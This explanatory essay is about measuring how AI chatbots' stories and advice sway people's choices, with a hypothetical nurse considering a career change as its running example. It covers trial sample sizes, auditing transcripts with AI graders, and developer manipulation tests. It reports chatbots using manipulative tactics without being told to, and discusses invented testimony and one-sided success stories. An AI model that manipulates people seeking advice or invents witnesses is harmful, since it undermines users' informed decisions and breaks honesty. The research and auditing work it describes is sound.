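People are also poor judges of what influenced them. In the coin-flip experiment, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's points when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other side.

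Asking the nurse whether Ruth's story influenced her would therefore reveal little, so researchers should compare the groups instead. The analysts did remember most of their decisions accurately, which suggests people can report what they chose more accurately than why they chose it. But reports of actions can also mislead, as the British trial's hobby group showed, so researchers could check for a confirmed application or a course enrolment, with the participants' permission.

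Asking people only straight after the conversation creates a different problem, because much of the effect may fade, as it did in the *Science* experiments. The nurse may also talk to a friend who teaches, look up the pay or get some sleep before she decides. An effect that disappears within a week may not matter for a decision that takes her six months, unless the chatbot persuaded her to pay a deposit that evening.

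### How many people a trial needs

In the avatar study, 18.4% of people who met a future self who had chosen option A switched to A, compared with 8.1% of the control group. Suppose those percentages were the true ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher can estimate the number of people needed in each group (*n*) as follows:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

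The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no answers vary, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.184 × 0.816 + 0.081 × 0.919) / 0.103² ≈ 166

The trial would need about 166 people in each group, or 664 for four groups. The avatar study had 38 and 37 people in these two groups, so it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting such a difference. If a fifth of the participants dropped out before a later follow-up, the researcher would have to recruit about 208 per group.

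That calculation compares advice with no advice. The difference between two kinds of advice is probably smaller, and the number of people needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a difference between 18% and 13% would take about 820 people per group.

Discrimination is harder still to measure because it is a difference between two percentages. In the invented example, about 160 people in each group would be enough to detect the rise in uptake of bad advice from 30% to 45%. Detecting the fall in discrimination from 40 to 35 percentage points would take about 2,600 people for each of the four combinations of form and quality, or more than 10,000 in all. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several cases, which is practical when the cases are about invented nurses but not when people are making decisions about their own careers.

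These estimates assume that the messages add no variation of their own. If some stories work much better than others, the trial needs more stories as well as more people.

### Auditing what a chatbot tells people

An experiment can show how stories affect people, but researchers need transcripts to see which stories a chatbot tells in ordinary use. Nepal and colleagues audited the career-reflection trial by comparing all 17,930 messages with the instructions the trial team had given the chatbot.

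Two people coded the same 40 messages for features such as praise, advice and challenges, then clarified the definitions where they had disagreed. They separately coded another 200. The researchers tested four language models on the messages where the two people agreed. For each feature, they chose a model that matched the human answers about as well as the two people had matched each other, and used it to code the remaining messages. They set this selection rule before seeing any scores.

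The team could check some instructions by counting. In the larger run, 72% of the chatbot's replies stayed within the two-sentence limit, and 98% of sessions ended as instructed. Instructions about manner needed human judgement. The team asked for "gently challenging" questions in the larger run but not in the earlier one, yet challenges were about equally rare in both (1.2% and 1.1% of messages).

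Models can break countable instructions too. In the student run, the chatbot was supposed to ask one question at a time, but 39% of its messages asked for several answers. The advantage of a countable rule is that someone can see when the model breaks it. An instruction to "be balanced" would therefore be a poor rule for an adviser that tells stories. An auditor could check more specific ones:

| What to count | Possible instruction | What the transcript can't show |
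|---|---|---|
| Stories about each option, and how they end | Don't tell stories about only one option | Whether the endings match real outcomes |
| Invented testimony, such as "When I changed careers" | Never present an invented person as real | Whether a person named without a source exists |
| Stories with a base rate in the same reply | Give the odds after a story, or admit that they are unknown | Whether the figure is correct |

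An auditor can also find a bias that no single user could see. Suppose a chatbot tells each of 100 nurses a story about someone who retrained. If it chose cases at random from the invented population, about 42 of the stories, give or take 10, would be about someone who is still teaching and happier. If 90 were, the chatbot would be favouring successes, even if each story were true. The proportion of happy endings should match the proportion in real outcomes, which may not be half.

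AI graders make such counts affordable, but they make mistakes on cases that people find hard to judge. Nepal's two coders agreed only weakly on what counted as a challenge (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One model matched their shared answers well (0.85), while the other three scored between 0.20 and 0.39. The test left out messages on which the coders disagreed, so it probably overstated how accurate all the models would be on difficult cases.

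*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI grader that looked for eight manipulative tactics in chatbot replies. The grader was right in 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of hard ones. The human answers for the hard cases were also uncertain, since experts agreed with the grader slightly more than with the ordinary people who had supplied those answers.

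A grader's small error rate matters most when the behaviour it is looking for is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain invented testimony, and the grader correctly classifies 95% of the replies with it and 95% of those without it. It will find 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flag 49 others, so only 28% of the flagged replies will be real cases. People should check the flagged replies before anyone publishes a rate, and should also read a sample of the replies the grader passed.

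Researchers without access to real conversations could ask another language model to play the nurse, but that may exaggerate the problem. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a side to argue for but did not tell it to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of replies to simulated users and 8.8% of replies to real people.

### What developers and public institutes test

The manipulation test by Akbulut and colleagues is one of the most detailed that an AI developer has published. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two nutritional supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it was told only to promote one option, without inventing facts. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

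Among people who initially favoured the other investment fund, 65% switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 62% after talking to the version without that instruction, and 35% after reading the cards. For supplements, the corresponding shares were 55%, 41% and 46%. In the policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when told to and 8.8% when not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts therefore can't replace measuring their effect on people.

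The test also gave people a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement. These choices came straight after the conversation and involved small sums and invented products and organisations, so the results are weak evidence about a decision such as changing careers.

Only the cards about supplements had testimonials. These were made-up reviews, such as one by a user who fell asleep in 15 minutes. The supplement cards were more effective than the ones about policies or funds, and the researchers suggest that reviews may have appealed to people more than analysts' views or summaries of search results. But the topics differed too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the testimonials caused the difference. The grader looked for eight tactics, which did not include inventing a witness or selecting stories that favor one side.

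The UK AI Security Institute has studied stories in the *Science* experiments and, separately, personal decisions in the British advice trial. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of research with over 80,000 participants.

The institute's recent work also measures real behaviour. In the last experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. A donation is stronger evidence than a change of opinion, but donating is easier than changing profession and takes effect immediately.

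In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people on financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The emotional decisions are closer to what people seek personal advice about than policies or investment funds are, but the experiment tested manipulation and did not compare stories with arguments.

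The reports that companies publish with new models mostly cover other risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises tests on influence operations, elections, mental health and users' well-being. In one test, Anthropic measured how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert campaign to influence the public. This doesn't show whether the model steers a person who asks it for advice.

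OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability until it revised its framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests on health, mental health and deceptive interactions with users. These tests could catch some false claims in advice, but probably not a true but unrepresentative success story.

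No known test by a developer or public institute compares stories with arguments in advice about someone's own life. Even a good laboratory test might overestimate the effect in everyday use. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not translated into real-world persuasion. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that real influence may be harder to achieve. Both discuss persuasion in general. Laboratory results may apply better to the nurse, because she has asked the chatbot a question and is waiting for the answer, whereas a political campaign first has to get people's attention.

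The British advice trial would need fairly few changes to compare stories with arguments. A new version could first record which option people favour, then give them matched stories or arguments with the same base rates, and ask them a year later what they did.
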